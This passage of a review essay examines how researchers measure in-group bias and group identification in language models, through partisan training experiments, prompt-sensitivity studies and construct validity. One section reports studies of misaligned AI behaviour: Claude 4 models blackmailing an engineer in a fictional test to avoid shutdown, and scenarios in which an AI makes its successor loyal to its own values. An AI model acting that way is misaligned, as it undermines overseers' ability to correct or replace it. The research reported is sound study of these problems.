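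One pass through the posts raised solidarity from 1.86 to 4.61 and hostility from 1.83 (1.82 in the preprint's text) to 6.50. The choice of posts also determined which group "they" referred to. The Republican and Democratic versions of the smallest GPT-2 were the same model trained on different corpora. The Republican version generated "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America", and the Democratic version generated "They are just as despicable as Trump supporters".

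They then used the smallest GPT-2 to test which sentences in the posts were responsible. They split the posts into sentences, picked out those that contained a word such as "we", "our", "they" or "them", and labelled each one positive, negative or neutral using VADER, a program that scores tone mainly from a list of emotional words. They then deleted either half or all of the positive sentences about "us", the negative sentences about "them", or both. This gave six reduced versions of the corpus, and they trained GPT-2 on each of these and on the full version.

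Training on the full corpus sharply raised both solidarity and hostility, especially when the posts were Republican. Deleting half of the positive "we" sentences or half of the negative "they" sentences lowered both biases only slightly, and deleting all of either kind lowered them further. Deleting all of both kinds brought the biases to about the level of the original GPT-2 (2.53 for solidarity and 2.34 for hostility) or below it, even though the model was still trained on thousands of partisan posts. Solidarity fell close to 1.

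It may seem surprising that deleting praise for "us" also reduces hostility to "them", but simple copying would have this effect. Suppose the posts contain 1,000 "we" sentences, of which 600 are positive, 300 neutral and 100 negative, and 1,000 "they" sentences, of which 400 are negative. Out-group hostility is then

(400 / 600) / (100 / 900) = 6

If someone deletes the 600 positive "we" sentences, a quarter of those that remain are negative, and hostility falls to

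(400 / 600) / (100 / 300) = 2

although nobody has touched a sentence about "them".

Simple copying is a weaker explanation for what happened when the researchers deleted half of the sentences. Deleting half of the positive "we" sentences halves the odds that a "we" sentence is positive, so a model that copied the rates in the posts should have shown about half the solidarity. The actual drop was small. VADER must have missed some relevant sentences, and the original training still had some influence. But the model may also have learned the partisan tone from the rest of the posts, including sentences without "we" or "they". If so, it learned what sort of person writes these posts, which is more general than how often praise follows "we". The result would then be closer to a persona set by training than to the predictor with two fixed rates described at the start.

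The experiment shows that text can cause in-group bias. It doesn't show that such a bias is merely a habit of phrasing, because Hu and colleagues measured only the partisan models' completions. They did not test whether the Republican GPT-2 also rated Republican sources as more trustworthy or gave Republicans more money in a game. GPT-2 is too weak for most such tests, but researchers could now run them on a larger model with the same training.

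### Real conversations and Chinese models

People rarely ask a chatbot to continue the words "We are", so Hu and colleagues also searched two public collections of real conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and analysed 25,395 sentences that began with "We are" or "They are". Solidarity was 1.80 in the chatbots' sentences and 1.86 in the users', while hostility was 1.57 and 2.58. The users were therefore about as partial to "us" as the chatbots were, but considerably harsher about "them". In the preprint, the chatbots' hostility was 1.40 in WildChat and 1.78 in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

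In the WildChat conversations, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed a solidarity of 1.71, although GPT-4 had shown none in the controlled test. The difference may come from the tasks. Users ask chatbots to write cover letters, speeches and company web pages, and in such texts "we" is the user's firm or team. If the models mimic their training text, their bias should vary with the kind of text in this way. A persona from the prompt could also explain the difference, since the user has in effect asked the chatbot to speak for somebody. Hu and colleagues also suggest that biased users may draw biased replies from the model.

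*Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment in Mandarin with five base models and five instruction-tuned ones. All ten showed both biases. In instruction-tuned models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Hunyuan, both odds ratios were around 1.4, while the base models leaned more towards hostility than solidarity. The effect is therefore not limited to English or to models from American companies.

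Written Chinese uses one character for "they" when the group is female and another when it is male or mixed. In the base models, the odds of a negative sentence were 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for the female "they" as for the other. Among the instruction-tuned models, only Qwen3-8B showed a clear difference, with a ratio of about 1.5, but the filters had removed over three quarters of its sentences. Training on text in which writers are harsher about women would explain such a difference, whereas simple favouritism towards the model's own group would not obviously do so, because both characters refer to out-groups.

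Liu and colleagues also put 240 social groups into openings such as "As old men, we believe". For most kinds of group, the results favored "we" over "they", most clearly for groups defined by gender, education or nationality, but for ethnic groups they favored "they". Liu and colleagues suggest that safety training had softened the model's treatment of sensitive groups, but they say they used the base version of Qwen3-8B, which should have had little such training. The reversal is at least as likely to come from a difference in how Chinese text discusses ethnic groups.

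In Chinese conversations from WildChat, the researchers found odds ratios of around 2 for the chatbots and hardly any bias among the users. They conclude that real interaction amplifies the bias, but the evidence for this is thin. The chatbots in WildChat are OpenAI's, so the comparison with the controlled test changes both the model and the setting. Users contributed only 493 of the 4,079 sentences, too few to detect a moderate bias reliably.

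### Learning from text about AI

The groups discussed so far have been groups of people. A model could learn to treat AIs as "us" only if its training text also describes how AIs behave and the model applies those descriptions to itself. Such descriptions are common in science fiction, news reports and research on AI safety.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether training text about AI has any effect on a model. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied only that text. One version learned from ordinary web text. A second learned from the same text without documents about AI or sinister non-human minds, which made up about 9% of the collection. The other two learned from ordinary text plus synthetic articles, stories and papers, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved either badly or well in high-stakes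 situations.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning contrary to what the AI's developers would want. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the official specification or to the AI's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they are the better test of whether the lesson generalised. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

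| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Text about AIs clearly affects what a model does when it speaks as an AI. The second row is especially informative because it concerns ordinary writing about AI that nobody wrote to train a model. The evidence that stories about bad AIs make models worse is weaker. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action 50% of the time, so 51% could mean that the model had no preference. The rate also did not increase on the questions without matching documents.

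Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the same further training as assistants. When they also prompted the models to be helpful and harmless, the one that had read about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, while the ordinary model did so 34% of the time. The model that had read about badly behaved AIs also did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because examples of bad behaviour make it easier for later training to identify and suppress that behaviour. Each model was small, trained only once and tested on two-option questions, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the direction of the larger differences.

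Anthropic found something similar in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* that the safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, so in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, most likely from science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. To address the problem, they trained the model on stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. In their best version, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

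The effect of the name suggests that "Claude" and "an AI" are partly separate characters for the model. If fiction has taught it that AIs stand together against humans, the resulting bias could appear when a prompt casts it as another AI and be weaker when it speaks as Claude. The evidence is indirect, because Kutasov and colleagues measured blackmail and sabotage, while Tice and colleagues measured deception, power-seeking and similar behaviour. A direct test would train matched models with and without stories about AIs siding with one another, then see whom each model favours in tasks unlike the stories.

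### A habit or a disposition?

These training experiments also provide evidence on whether a tendency learned from text is superficial. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted temptations much like those in the tests, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, and to about 1% with more of these examples. They then achieved the same improvement with far less text, using conversations in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma but is never tempted itself. Learning to give good advice changed how the model acted, which is hard to explain as copying phrases.

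In another Anthropic experiment, training on documents that explained a model's intended values, and then on sample conversations, cut the rate of such misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither kind of training alone produced nearly as large a drop.

The evidence is less consistent about when the text must be added. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding their documents near the end of pretraining. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that adds reflections on values, written in the first person as the assistant, to about 10% of pretraining documents. Adding these only in a late stage worked less well and did not improve the model's choices in dilemmas about AI risk. First-person text might take longer to have an effect, but the two projects differ in many other ways that could explain the results instead.

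The strongest contrary evidence comes from Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a job in which a model chooses which ship to send on a trading run, either by maximising profit or by following a charter with seven rules. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents describing dispatchers who follow the charter, then on 8,192 worked examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two later led to different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

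The researchers then repeated the training with 164 (2%) of the examples replaced by ones that put profit first. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still described the rules correctly and endorsed them about as often as before.

Baines and colleagues also varied how much the charter's choice cost. The model trained without the conflicting examples kept to the charter even as that choice became more expensive, while the model trained with them abandoned the charter more readily as the price rose. When the researchers replaced worked examples with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, a related model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and then chose the cheaper option anyway.

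Dispatching ships by an invented charter is a new and narrow skill, and it may be easier to undo than attitudes that appear throughout a model's pretraining text. Still, the result shows that a model's choices can stop matching what it endorses after very little training. A model trained on stories of AI solidarity might express solidarity with other AIs when asked, but still divide money evenly between an AI and a person.

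## How much does the result depend on the wording of the prompt?

Researchers usually measure a model's in-group bias with only a few prompts, and other prompts might give a different result. For example, text-davinci-003's in-group solidarity halved when Hu and colleagues replaced their two-word prompt with a longer one. Whether such a change is evidence against group identification depends on what the new prompt altered.

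A model shows prompt sensitivity if its answer changes when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning. The rewording might list the options in another order, number them instead of lettering them, or ask for a "view" instead of an "opinion". Telling the model that it is a Republican, or bringing a rival group into the conversation, is a change of context rather than a rewording, because it alters the situation itself.

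Prompt sensitivity counts against identification, but context sensitivity does not. A person's attitude to a group doesn't depend on whether "agree" comes before "disagree", so if the order determines the answer, something other than an attitude produced it. A change of context affects people too. For example, a Catholic engineer does not think as a Catholic while she checks a beam.

It is sometimes unclear whether a change in wording should change the answer. One test is whether somebody who held the attitude would have a reason to answer the two versions differently. Swapping the order of the options gives them no reason to, but replacing "group" with "team" might, because "team" suggests a contest even though the two words mean nearly the same.

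If rewording the prompt moves a model's preference for its own group between 6 and 8 on a scale from −10 to 10, the bias is present under every wording and only its strength changes. There may be no bias to explain if the preference instead ranges from −3 to 3.

### Option order in surveys

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, in which the US Census Bureau asks people about their sex, health insurance, income and so on. The researchers recorded the probability that each model gave to "A", "B" and the other option letters as its next token. They then reordered the options many times, keeping the letters in alphabetical order, and measured each model's preference for the letter A:

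A-bias = P(model picks "A") − 1/*k*

where *k* is the number of options. All the models had a substantial A-bias, and it was about as strong in instruction-tuned models as in base models.

Suppose a model answering a survey gives 80% to whichever option is labeled A. When asked for its sex, it seems to represent a population that is 80% male if "male" is listed first, and 80% female if "female" is. Averaging over both orders gives 50%, which doesn't reflect any view.

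Averaged over the different orders of the answer options, the base models' answers were spread almost evenly over the options on every question, including one on whether the respondent had given birth in the past year, to which most Americans answer no. Instruction-tuned models' answers varied more from question to question but were closer to an even spread than to the US population's answers. GPT-4, the best match to the population, was closer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

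A model that spreads its answers evenly across the options can also appear to share a group's views. Earlier researchers compared models' survey answers with those of different groups of Americans, and found base models closest to people who were politically moderate, had low incomes, or were Protestant or Catholic. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that these groups' answers were the most evenly spread. A model that answers at random will match such groups best, whatever its training text contained.

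### Forced and open answers to political questions

The Political Compass Test is a questionnaire with 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned", and four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It places people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. Researchers who gave the test to language models usually instructed the model to pick one of the four answers. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models without that instruction.

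Four of the ten models never picked an answer, and even the most compliant, a version of Mistral 7B, picked one for only 76% of the statements. In 95 of the 100 non-answers that the researchers read, the model said it could not express an opinion. When the prompt demanded a choice, some models made one. GPT-3.5 gave a valid answer at least 81% of the time, but GPT-4 almost never did, even when the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose their job.

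Röttger and colleagues next put the forced questions to GPT-3.5 and Mistral in ten nearly identical ways. When they asked GPT-3.5 how it "perceives" the statements, it scored −1.5 on the economic scale and −1.9 on the social one. When they asked it to "state" its opinion, it scored −3.2 and −4.4. This gap is larger than the one the test's website showed between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. GPT-3.5 agreed with 23 of the 62 statements in one wording but disagreed in another, and Mistral did so with 14. Yet both models stayed on the left and libertarian side in all ten wordings, so the direction of their answers was more reliable than the exact score.

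The researchers also had these two models write blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts taking a clear stance on each statement. On 19 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed in its own prose. Mistral did this on 23. No statement changed in the opposite direction, which suggests that the multiple-choice format encourages agreement or that the request for an opinion piece encourages disagreement. People's answers also depend somewhat on how a question is asked, but Röttger and colleagues consider the instability in models much more extreme.

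### Are newer models steadier?

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared seven kinds of rewording on instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They used both factual questions and questions about opinions and values. For each question and kind of rewording, they calculated a consistency score, the share of versions in which the model gave its most common answer.

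| What changed | Consistency on factual questions | Consistency on opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Layout and spacing | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Labels of the options | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The wording made little difference, but the order of the options made a very large one. A model that always chose the first of four options would have a consistency of 0.25 if each option came first equally often. The score of 0.33 on opinion questions is only slightly higher. Kamal and colleagues name only the model families, so the models tested may not be the newest or largest.

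More advanced models give similar results when questions are reworded, provided researchers average over several questions. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, an 18-item questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, then paraphrased every item and asked again. The models' average scores, on a scale from 0 to 5, changed by 0.15 on average, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation is partly due to a pattern common to all the models, which scored highest on "enticing", but a change of 0.15 is still small on this scale.

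Individual answers are still less reliable. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) reports that swapping the options changed 17% to 31% of the choices made by Qwen3-32B, Gemma 4-12B and Ministral 3-14B. In *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026) found a similar weakness in GPT-6 Luna Decisions, an OpenAI model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, when it classified rows of data, a task that involves no attitudes. It always gave the same answer when they sent an identical request twice, but reversing the options changed 23% of its classifications, nearly always to the option now listed first. A model need not be this sensitive, since three similar models from other developers changed only 2% to 8% of their classifications when the researchers renamed or reordered the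 options.

A measurement of average in-group bias can be sound even when individual answers are unstable, as long as the changes cancel out. If reordering the options changes 20 answers out of 100, ten in each direction, the average stays the same. The changes will not cancel out if the in-group option always comes first, because a model that tends to pick the first option would then appear to favor its in-group.

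It is unclear how much a model's size reduces its sensitivity to wording. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 50 open models in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* and found that larger ones were less sensitive, as were models with further training or with worked examples in the prompt. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) found no general trend with size. The study collected 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries and asked models in five multiple-choice wordings whether they supported or opposed each post. Llama's consistency rose from 37% with 1 billion weights to 62% with 8 billion, but Gemma 3's fell from 64% with 4 billion to 50% with 12 billion. However, the five wordings were not exact paraphrases. One asked about compatibility and another about support, which a person could reasonably answer differently.

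### How much comes from the scoring?

Some apparent prompt sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on questions that have right answers. When they scored multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities of the options, much as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had done, Gemma 2 got between 25% and 90% on the same science test, depending on the template. They then let the models write their answers and had another model judge whether each one meant the same as the correct answer. The standard deviation of Gemma 2's score across templates fell from 28 percentage points to half a point.

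The ranking of the models also became steadier. Hua and colleagues ranked four open models under each template and calculated the average correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order every time. The average rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

This is a good reason to be cautious about findings based on option probabilities, but the problem remains for attitudes. Röttger and colleagues checked their scoring of open-ended answers against human readers, who almost always agreed with it, and GPT-3.5 still contradicted itself between templates on 13 of the 62 statements. Accuracy can also stay steady while individual answers change. In a sample of answers that people checked for Hua and colleagues, 27% of the questions had a right answer under some templates and a wrong one under others.

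Osman and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement by checking 30 cases by hand in which a model's multiple-choice answers, its reply to the politician and its comment on the post did not all match. Of the 90 labels, only three were mistakes by the model that did the scoring, while 22 concerned weak or qualified support or opposition. Further training as an assistant makes such borderline cases more common. Gemma 3 gave neutral answers 3% of the time as a base model and 22% after instruction tuning. A change from neutral to mild support is far less serious than one from support to opposition, so it makes sense to count them separately.

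### What changes with the persona?

Giving a model a persona changes the context, so its answers should change. Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024) measured by how much in *Persona Setting Pitfall*. They asked GPT-4o how far it agreed with six statements typical of Republicans and six typical of Democrats, on a scale from −3 to 3, and asked about each statement 100 times. They did this with no identity assigned in the prompt, then with a Republican identity, and then with a Democratic one.

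| Identity in the prompt | Republican statements | Democratic statements | Gap in favour of Democratic statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.53 | 2.43 | 3.96 |
| Republican | 0.90 | −0.54 | −1.44 |
| Democrat | −2.54 | 2.84 | 5.38 |

Changing the identity changed which side GPT-4o disfavoured, as one would expect if the model was playing a prompted persona. But the identity did not determine everything. If it had, and if the two sets of statements were equally easy to accept, the last two gaps would have been equal and opposite. Their average would then be zero, whereas it is actually

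(5.38 − 1.44) / 2 = 1.97

This is about half the gap that GPT-4o showed with no identity, so some of its liberal lean seems to persist when the party changes. The remaining gap could also come from the choice of statements. One of the Republican statements says that nobody can feel naturally homosexual, which many Republicans would reject, so even a perfect impersonation might leave a gap.

The prompts gave the model political opinions as well as a party label. The Republican prompt, for example, included the view that government should provide fewer services and leave more to the free market. When Dong and colleagues used only the label or only the opinions, the pattern was the same but much weaker. A large part of the effect may therefore come from combining the two.

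The same group had found a similar pattern with cultural values in *I Am Not Them* (Dong, Zhunis and colleagues, 2024). They gave models an individualist persona in English, German and French, and a collectivist one in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. On average, the persona lowered agreement with the opposite values about three times as much as it raised agreement with its own. Because each persona appeared only in certain languages, the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the persona from that of the language.

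Broader beliefs seem to depend less on the persona. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues told their models "You are an AI agent" or "You are a philosopher", the scores for whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive did not change. The philosopher prompt did change more specific views, for instance by moving the models towards a spiritual view of reality. The AI agent prompt had little effect on either kind of belief, perhaps because the default assistant already speaks as an AI.

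However, a score that stays the same under every persona doesn't necessarily reflect a conviction. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) warns that a small model scoring at the centre of a political scale under every persona probably doesn't have a carefully balanced ideology. It may be answering more or less at random because it can't do the task.

Personas can also affect which facts a model accepts. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, gave a model a persona and a multiple-choice question. They then showed it answers from two other agents, one with a similar persona and one with a different persona, and asked the question again. They analysed only cases in which the model had been right the first time. When both agents were wrong, they calculated a "Tribe Coefficient":

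TC = P(model adopts the similar agent's answer) − P(model adopts the dissimilar agent's answer)

On a set of difficult exam questions, GPT-4o's coefficient was 4 percentage points when the two agents differed only slightly in their similarity to the model's persona, and 21 points when they differed most. Qwen3-8B's rose from 0 to 36 points, with a brief dip below zero. The preference also affected accuracy. When the agents differed most, GPT-4o's final answer was right 87% of the time if only the similar agent was right, and 58% of the time if only the dissimilar one was.

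Similarity may not be the only cause. In one sample prompt, the model plays a software engineer, the similar agent is an analytical data scientist, and the dissimilar agent is an artist who prefers intuition. Trusting the data scientist on an exam question could be a judgement about competence. The personas came from a large and varied collection, so expertise will not always have favoured the similar agent. Still, a cleaner test would give both agents the same job and vary only something irrelevant to the question, such as their home town.

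When Lei and colleagues hid the other agents' personas, the bias nearly disappeared. This is weak evidence about the cause, because the model then had no other way to tell which agent was similar. More informatively, a single instruction not to let similarity influence its judgement substantially reduced GPT-4o's bias. This is more consistent with a prompted persona than with a lasting attachment, though people may also judge more fairly when someone reminds them to.

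### Reporting a result over many wordings

Suppose a researcher gives two models a test that scores in-group bias from 0 to 10, using four wordings with the same meaning. The scores in this example are invented.

| Wording | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| Mean | 4 | 4 | 0 |

A researcher who used only wording 1 or 3 would conclude that A is more biased, while one who used only wording 2 or 4 would conclude that B is. Either could get a tiny margin of error by running the test a thousand times, because repetition averages out the randomness in the model's output, but it would not remove the effect of the wording.

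A better margin of error treats the four wordings as a sample of all the reasonable ways to ask. The differences in the last column have a standard deviation of √(40/3) ≈ 3.65, so their mean has a standard error of 3.65/√4 ≈ 1.83. With only four wordings, the 95% confidence interval extends 3.18 standard errors either way, from −5.8 to 5.8. The models have the same average in this sample, but the true difference could be large in either direction. Narrowing the interval to one point either way would take about 50 wordings.

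Hua and colleagues' ranking measure shows the same problem. With two models, the correlation between two wordings is 1 if they rank the models the same way and −1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Two of the six pairs of wordings agree and four disagree, so the average correlation is −0.33.

The researcher could report: "Both models averaged 4.0 over four wordings. Scores ranged from 2 to 6 for A and from 1 to 6 for B, and each model scored higher on two wordings. The mean difference was 0 (95% interval −5.8 to 5.8)." The report should also list the wordings, say how often the model refused, and show how much the answers vary when the researcher repeats an identical prompt. Each option should appear equally often in each position. In a test with personas, every persona should appear with every wording, because otherwise an effect of the wording can be mistaken for an effect of the persona.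 The same precautions apply to games where models divide points.

Some researchers now use far more than 50 wordings. *IssueBench* (2025) combines 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, with 3,916 templates taken from real requests for writing help to make 2,490,576 prompts. It counts a model as biased on an issue only if the model consistently tends towards one stance.

Researchers can also discard the unstable answers, but they must then report how many they discarded. In one test by Osman and colleagues, at least four of the five multiple-choice wordings agreed for 1,460 of 2,000 posts, and the model's reply and comment also matched for only 714 of these. A score based on those 714 posts would cover only the third or so of posts on which the model was consistent, and even consistent answers may not measure what the researcher intended.

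Röttger and colleagues recommend limiting claims to the setting of the test. Their data support the claim that GPT-3.5 scored left of centre in ten wordings of a forced-choice questionnaire, but not the broader claim that it is left-wing, because many of its answers were different in the blog posts.

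## Do surveys and scales made for people measure the same thing in a model?

A model can answer a questionnaire consistently across fifty wordings and still lack the trait the questionnaire is meant to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Psychologists have spent decades establishing it for their questionnaires, but they tested people, and their results may not carry over to language models.

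### How psychologists validate a test

A company can check an aptitude test for typists against how fast the people it hires can type. Tests of anxiety and group identification have no such standard, because nobody can observe these traits directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) describe how to validate such tests. They call the trait a construct, an attribute that psychologists suppose people have and expect to affect their scores. Researchers use a theory of the construct to predict what the scores should and shouldn't correlate with, then test those predictions.

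In their example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Anxiety is more likely, because the scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense each student is and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims.

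Researchers can also check a scale by comparing groups that ought to score differently on it. Thurstone and Chave devised a scale of attitudes towards the church and showed that church members scored differently from people who never attended. Few people would have trusted the scale if the two groups had scored alike, even though churchgoing is not the same thing as the attitude.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, pointed out that every score depends on the method as well as the trait. Scores on an honesty questionnaire, for example, partly reflect how people answer questionnaires in general, including some people's tendency to agree with almost anything. To separate trait from method, a researcher has to measure at least two traits by at least two methods. Different measures of the same trait should agree (convergent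 validity), and they should agree more closely than measures of different traits do, even when those share a method (discriminant validity).

Many tests of the time failed. In a 1934 study by Kelley and Krey, schoolchildren rated their classmates for courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and these ratings correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78. But the ratings for each trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test for the same trait. The children probably based all four ratings on one general opinion of each classmate.

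Attitudes can be just as hard to measure. Burwen and Campbell used interviews and a checklist to study attitudes towards fathers, bosses and peers. The interview and checklist results for attitudes towards the boss had a correlation of −0.10, so at least one method was not measuring that attitude. The correlation of 0.64 between attitudes towards fathers and bosses in the interviews may therefore not be evidence of a general attitude to authority.

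Before researchers interpret a model's score as they would a person's, they should check that the model's answers have the same factor structure as people's, meaning that answers to the same groups of questions are correlated. They should also check that different ways of measuring the trait give similar results, that the trait is distinct from other traits, and that the score predicts the model's behaviour.

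### A questionnaire that measures answering style

Suppose a researcher gives many models a questionnaire about in-group bias and a task in which they divide points between their own group and another. She also measures the models' tidiness with a second questionnaire and a task in which they sort a folder of files. The correlations in this table are invented.

| Measures compared | Same trait? | Same method? | Correlation |
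|---|---|---|---|
| Bias questionnaire and points task | Yes | No | 0.15 |
| Bias questionnaire and tidiness questionnaire | No | Yes | 0.70 |
| Bias questionnaire and filing task | No | No | 0.12 |

The bias questionnaire predicts a model's self-reported tidiness far better than it predicts whom the model favours. Tidiness has nothing to do with in-group bias, so the 0.70 probably comes from something the questionnaires have in common. For example, a model that tends to agree with statements will score high on both.

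A simple model shows how much of the score this could explain. Suppose each questionnaire score is a sum of independent parts,

score = *a* × trait + *b* × answering style + noise

where the score, the trait and the style all have a standard deviation of 1. If style has the same weight in both questionnaires and the traits are unrelated, the correlation between the questionnaires is *b*². Style therefore accounts for 70% of the variation in the scores, which leaves at most 30% for in-group bias. If the points task measured in-group bias perfectly, *a* would be 0.15, and bias would account for only 0.15², or about 2%. The true share lies between 2% and 30%, depending on how good the points task is. Either way, the questionnaire mainly measures answering style.

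The correlation of 0.15 would be much weaker evidence on its own. Cronbach and Meehl note that when two measures disagree, the problem may be in either measure or in the theory. A correlation of 0.15 is also normal for people. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites a review by Dang, King and Inzlicht, who found that self-reports and behavioural measures of the same trait typically correlate at only about 0 to 0.20.

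### Do models' answers have the same structure?

Most research on this question uses personality questionnaires that psychologists have tested on very large numbers of people. The most common ones measure the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Factor analysis, a statistical method, shows that people's answers form five fairly separate clusters.

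Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They first checked whether the models contradicted themselves. Each trait has some reversed items, so a questionnaire might contain both "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted". On a scale from 1 to 5, researchers score a reversed item as 6 minus the answer. Sühr and colleagues defined a respondent's agree bias as

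agree bias = average score on ordinary items − average score on reversed items

Someone who strongly agrees with everything has an agree bias of 5 − 1 = 4, while a consistent respondent should be near 0. About a million people averaged close to 0. GPT-4's agree bias was 0.6, higher than that of 89% of people. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each had a bias of about 1.5, which is very unusual for a person.

Factor analysis needs answers that vary, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered most questions the same way every time. The researchers therefore had the models answer a 60-item questionnaire as 100 different personas, such as a vegan in marketing who practises yoga. None of the models' answers formed the five clusters found in people's answers. On an index of how well the five-trait theory fits, where 0.95 is acceptable, GPT-4 scored 0.53 to 0.58 and the other models scored lower. People also fell short of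 0.95, scoring 0.71 on a different questionnaire.

Despite this poor fit, GPT-4's answers looked highly reliable. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to a scale's items rise and fall together, was at least 0.90 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for people. A researcher who calculated only alpha might conclude that the questionnaire worked better on GPT-4. Sühr and colleagues argue that alpha can't be interpreted as reliability when the underlying structure doesn't fit. Answers can also be too consistent. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as substitutes for human respondents in workplace psychology, lists both "over-coherence" and a restricted range of answers among the models' failures.

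The rating scale may be part of the problem. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of psychological research on language models, describes a study by Ye and colleagues that inferred models' values from text they wrote freely. These values largely fit the pattern psychologists expect from people, unlike the models' answers to the usual questionnaires. Free text may be a better way to study models, but text mimicry would also produce this pattern, because people's values are correlated in the writing that models learn from.

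### Socially desirable answers

People tend to present themselves favourably on questionnaires, and models do too. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item personality questionnaire in batches, starting a new conversation for each batch. GPT-4's neuroticism score fell from 2.87 out of 5 when it got one question at a time to 2.02 when it got 20, while its scores for the other four traits, which are more desirable, rose by 0.73 to 0.96 points. The average change was 1.20 standard deviations of human scores, enough to move an average person to about the 88th percentile.

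All the models Salecha and colleagues tested changed their answers in the desirable direction, and larger, newer models generally changed more. The researchers think the models inferred that they were taking a personality test. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify the test more than 90% of the time from five randomly chosen questions. When the researchers told GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test, its answers to single questions changed about as much as when it got five at once. A tendency to agree can't explain all of this, because about half the change remained when every item was reversed.

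A scale of group identification could have the same problem. If a model gets 14 statements in a row about its bond with other AIs, the purpose is obvious. A model whose training rewarded even-handedness might then deny any attachment, even if it would express some when given just one of the statements among unrelated questions. Another model might claim to feel close to humanity because it learned that users like to hear this. Researchers could check for either effect by varying the number of statements in each conversation, as Salecha and colleagues did.

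### Do self-reports predict behaviour?

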